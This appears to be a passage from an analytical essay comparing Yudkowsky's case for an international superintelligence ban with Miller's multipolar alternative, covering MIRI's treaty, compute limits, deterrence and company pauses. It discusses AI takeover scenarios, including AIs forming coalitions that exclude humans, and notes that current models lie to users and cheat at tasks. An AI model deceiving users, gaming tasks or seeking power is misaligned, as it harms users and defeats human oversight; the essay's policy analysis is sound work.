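In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, and was ready to move his project to Australia or China to escape it. He now wants the American and Chinese governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, by bombing data centres if necessary. Miller still wants many AI systems that hold one another in check, and he thinks a halt would make a single dominant AI more likely.

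### From building the first superintelligence to banning it

MIRI gave up its original plan in stages. At the end of 2020 its leaders reported that the research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for a worldwide end to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would come before research. He said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction.

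Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a ban in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a neural network a chosen goal, so a trained system will probably pursue something its developers did not intend. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would kill everyone, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of using the world's resources, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

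The book's thesis is narrower than its title, because it covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, followed in November 2025. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that companies cannot reliably stop today's models from lying to users or cheating at tasks. This is good evidence that present methods are imperfect, but weaker evidence that they would fail fatally, since companies correct many faults once they see them. Whether they would depends largely on whether the first serious fault in a superintelligence would leave anyone time to correct it.

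Yudkowsky has kept most of his argument from the 2000s, including its premises about speed, power and careless goals. But he no longer expects programmers to give an AI good goals before a careless team builds one, so he now concludes that nobody should build one. In 2008 he thought it impossible for the whole world to give up a technology, because one defector could ruin everything. His proposed treaty is meant to solve this by having the strongest countries stop defectors.

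Miller's circle has changed its plans much less. *Gaming the Future* restates the group's earlier case, and Foresight now offers grants for secure AI. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller*, Miller argued that people misdiagnose the danger when they worry about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He was more concerned about one entity gaining unchecked power and again recommended something like the separation of powers.

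### Miller and Yudkowsky in 2025

Miller and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreement in a four-hour conversation, moderated by Christine Peterson, that Foresight released in September 2025. According to Foresight's description, reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, both want AI to benefit people without threatening their existence, but they reach opposite conclusions about strategy. Yudkowsky advocates an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. Miller argues that such a pause would increase the chance of a superintelligent singleton, which he sees as the greatest danger.

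They differ most on whether the number of superintelligences matters. The table draws on their other writings as well as the conversation.

| | Miller | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence | The greatest danger | Everyone dies |
| Many superintelligences | The best hope, if they hold one another in check | Everyone dies, because the AIs cooperate without people |
| A worldwide halt | Makes a singleton more likely | The best chance of survival |

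In 2001 Yudkowsky, too, thought the number of superintelligences mattered, because he expected one Friendly superintelligence to protect people from all the others. He now expects any superintelligence built with current methods to be fatal, so having several would not help.

The time they spent on each subject reflects this. In the chapter list that Lifeboat Foundation reprints, the chapter on delaying superintelligence lasts less than four minutes, while two chapters on coalitions, including one called "Coalition dynamics and human exclusion", last more than half an hour. If powerful AIs would form a coalition that excluded people, Miller's alternative to a treaty fails regardless of the treaty's faults.

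Another chapter covers Kasparov versus the World, a 1999 chess game that bears on Miller's view that civilization is already a superintelligence. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played against about 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. He won, but by his own account he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters would have lost to him easily on their own, so the group was much stronger than its typical member. But it still lost, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead of civilization than Kasparov was of the voters.

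### What a treaty would have to control

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Nobody could train a new model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much computation, although people could keep using existing models.

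The coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. An owner could therefore easily avoid the monitoring, but would find it much harder to train a banned model in secret.

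Better training methods would weaken these limits. If methods became twice as efficient every year, then after ten years a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes about 10^27 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on AI algorithms. This ban would be harder to enforce without intruding on people's lives. Inspectors can count chips, but researchers can work out algorithms on paper, so finding forbidden research would require knowing a lot about what scientists read, write and tell their colleagues.

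In January 2026 Yudkowsky discussed enforcing a ban on superintelligence in an online conversation with Sandberg, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, all of whom he knew from the Extropians list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he proposed that the United States and China be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if the bombing started a conventional war.

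Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal in *Time*, and people still argue about it. In the debate *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the AI engineer John Alioto called the article violent rhetoric, and Shapira rejected that description. Strict enforcement must ultimately rest on force, but a threat to bomb data centres is credible mainly against weak countries. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other could attack only by risking nuclear war, and no stronger power could make either comply. A treaty that could compel both would need something close to a singleton, and without one it depends on both continuing to agree.

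### How a halt could lead to a singleton

Miller's conclusion would be right if a halt stopped honest developers but not a secret project. Suppose a government secretly continued at a tenth of the old pace while everyone else stood still. After ten years, it would be a year of progress ahead of every rival. Inspections make this less likely, since a serious project would need thousands of chips, but a project that evaded inspection would gain more from secrecy than it could today.

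The end of a halt could be dangerous too. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, the first project to restart could use 32 times as much hardware as before. Its AI might then improve much more abruptly than it would have without the halt, and Yudkowsky has long argued that abrupt improvement favours a single winner. A treaty could prevent this by limiting chip production as well as training.

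A ban could lead to a singleton most directly through the treaty's own council. If the council decided when superintelligence was safe enough to build, it could also decide who would build it. The United States and China might then run a joint project with most of the world's chips and no legal competitors. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, although they think the risk is greater on the present path.

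The council as drafted would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It would control one technology, but not taxes or territory, and either of its main members could leave and keep its own nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has given a few powerful countries a privileged position since 1970, and none of them has come to rule the world. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since then. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a ban on it would have to prevent every such failure.

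Miller opposes a pause, but Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, proposes something closer to a treaty. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*, she suggests that many parties agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop and enforce the agreement together through cryptographic monitoring. She worries that a single controller would lock in one set of values, whereas societies have made progress by letting groups try different ones. Her plan would spread enforcement more widely than MIRI's, but it would still need monitors that nobody could evade and some way to deal with a powerful country that refused.

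### When fear of a takeover is enough to start a war

An AI project that seems close to taking over the world may provoke its rivals into attacking first. Foresight Institute calls this "first-strike instability" and points out that it can arise even if no AI could take over the world, as long as people believe one could.

Suppose country B thinks there is a 30% chance that country A is about to take over the world with a superintelligent AI, and counts a takeover as a loss of 100. B's expected loss from waiting is 30, so attacking A's data centres looks better if B would lose only 20 by doing it. Now suppose A is not building such an AI but knows what B believes. If A would lose 40 by being attacked and 20 by striking first, it has a reason to strike first. The two countries could therefore fight over an AI that does not exist, even if both reason correctly.

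This danger is also a reason to have a treaty. If inspections convinced B that the chance of a takeover was only 10%, its expected loss from waiting would fall to 10 and it would no longer gain by attacking. But the inspections would have to be convincing, because under a ban, evidence of one hidden data centre could cause more alarm than an openly run project does today.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could create stability. Under what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, each major power deters its rivals from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. They compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence and present it as a situation that may soon exist between major powers rather than as a call to attack anyone.

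The nuclear comparison is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can hit back after a surprise attack, so the attacker gains nothing. Under MAIM, the attacker may succeed in ending its rival's project. Stability therefore depends on each side knowing which projects will provoke an attack and avoiding them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

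This is awkward for Miller, because the secure computers he wants for a world of many AIs would also protect a secret singleton project against everything short of bombs.

### Whether defence can keep up with attack

A world of many developers has a different weakness, because it gives more people access to dangerous technology. Duettmann accepts that AI could let far more people, with far less money, develop weapons able to destroy civilization. She says nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in the short run.

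Participants in the January 2026 discussion considered "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a saying that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If it takes an IQ of 160 today, about 250,000 people alive would qualify. After 30 years the requirement would fall to 140, and about 31 million people would qualify. The saying is a joke, and nobody has measured such a trend, but it shows how quickly a small fall in difficulty could increase the number of possible attackers.

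Mindplex reports that others in the discussion answered with a "technological immune system", including vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. They also favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety. Five independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one attack in 100,000. But if AI made attacks so easy that people tried a million of them, about ten would succeed. Whether ten successes are acceptable depends on whether one can kill everyone.

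Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned this approach into a programme called "d/acc" in November 2023. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. This fits the agoric view well, since many groups can build such defences without a central authority's permission.

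Defenders also need enough time to use them. If developers gave defenders each new model first, they would have roughly four months before open-weight models caught up. That can be enough for software, since Mozilla repaired Firefox in about two months. But vaccines take longer. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. At that speed, people with a downloaded model could release a new disease long before a vaccine was ready.

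Ben Goertzel, who has worked on decentralised AI for decades, sees another weak point in that someone could copy part of an open AI network, remove its good goals and train it to pursue worse ones. *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes splitting the part that directs the network's reasoning into encrypted pieces on many computers. A thief with only a few pieces could not run it, because enough of the computers would have to work together on each important decision.

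He acknowledges that an authorised group could still ask the network to do something terrible, that an attacker could train an imitation by watching its answers, and that a young network would have little protection. His goal also shows how hard it is to keep the two views apart. He wants to build a "global AI brain" that belongs to everyone and is more powerful than anything with a single owner. If it succeeded completely, it could itself become a singleton, even though it would run on computers with many different owners.

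### What one company's pause achieves

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his explanation in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company improved the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

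The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that it would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, though he thought his model's estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) studies this proposal with the same forecasting model that Lifland's group built.

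| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Fully automated AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Fully automated AI research about 2 months later (60–90 days) | Superintelligence 126 days later |

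A waiting period has a larger effect because companies repeat it with every model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is about a third of a year.

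A pause by one company can also narrow or widen the gap between competitors. If a company with a three-month lead stops for six weeks, its lead shrinks to about six weeks, but if the company behind it stops instead, the lead grows to four and a half months. A pause by the most cautious company alone therefore helps to keep power divided only if that company is ahead.

The same problem exists between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's delay had little effect, which supports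 his view but is not evidence that a worldwide halt to research would achieve as little.

### Slowing down while spreading power

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks people can build it safely. Lifland doubts that anyone will learn to align superintelligence within a year or two, and America's lead over China is too short to allow many years of delay. He would therefore pause American AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

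More raised a different objection in the January discussion, that people are dying of ageing and advanced AI might save them. Ageing kills roughly 40 million people a year, so a ten-year halt could lead to 400 million deaths if AI would otherwise have ended ageing at once. Scher and colleagues write that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If a ten-year halt cut that to 5%, it would save an expected 400 million of the eight billion people alive today. On these assumptions, the halt would save as many people as it would lose, before counting future generations. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain without a halt, so for him the case for a halt is much stronger.

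A slowdown need not concentrate power. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors at the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan responds to Miller's main worry, but it may be hard to slow research while spreading power, because inspectors can watch five companies more easily than 50 and each new developer is another that might cheat.

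Buterin has suggested a temporary halt that would give its enforcers less power to choose who gets ahead. In January 2025 he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorization every week. The signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so the signers could not shut down only their enemies. A government that made its own chips without this control could still evade the halt.

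In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So far the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A treaty like MIRI's would require each country to let the other check how it uses its chips.
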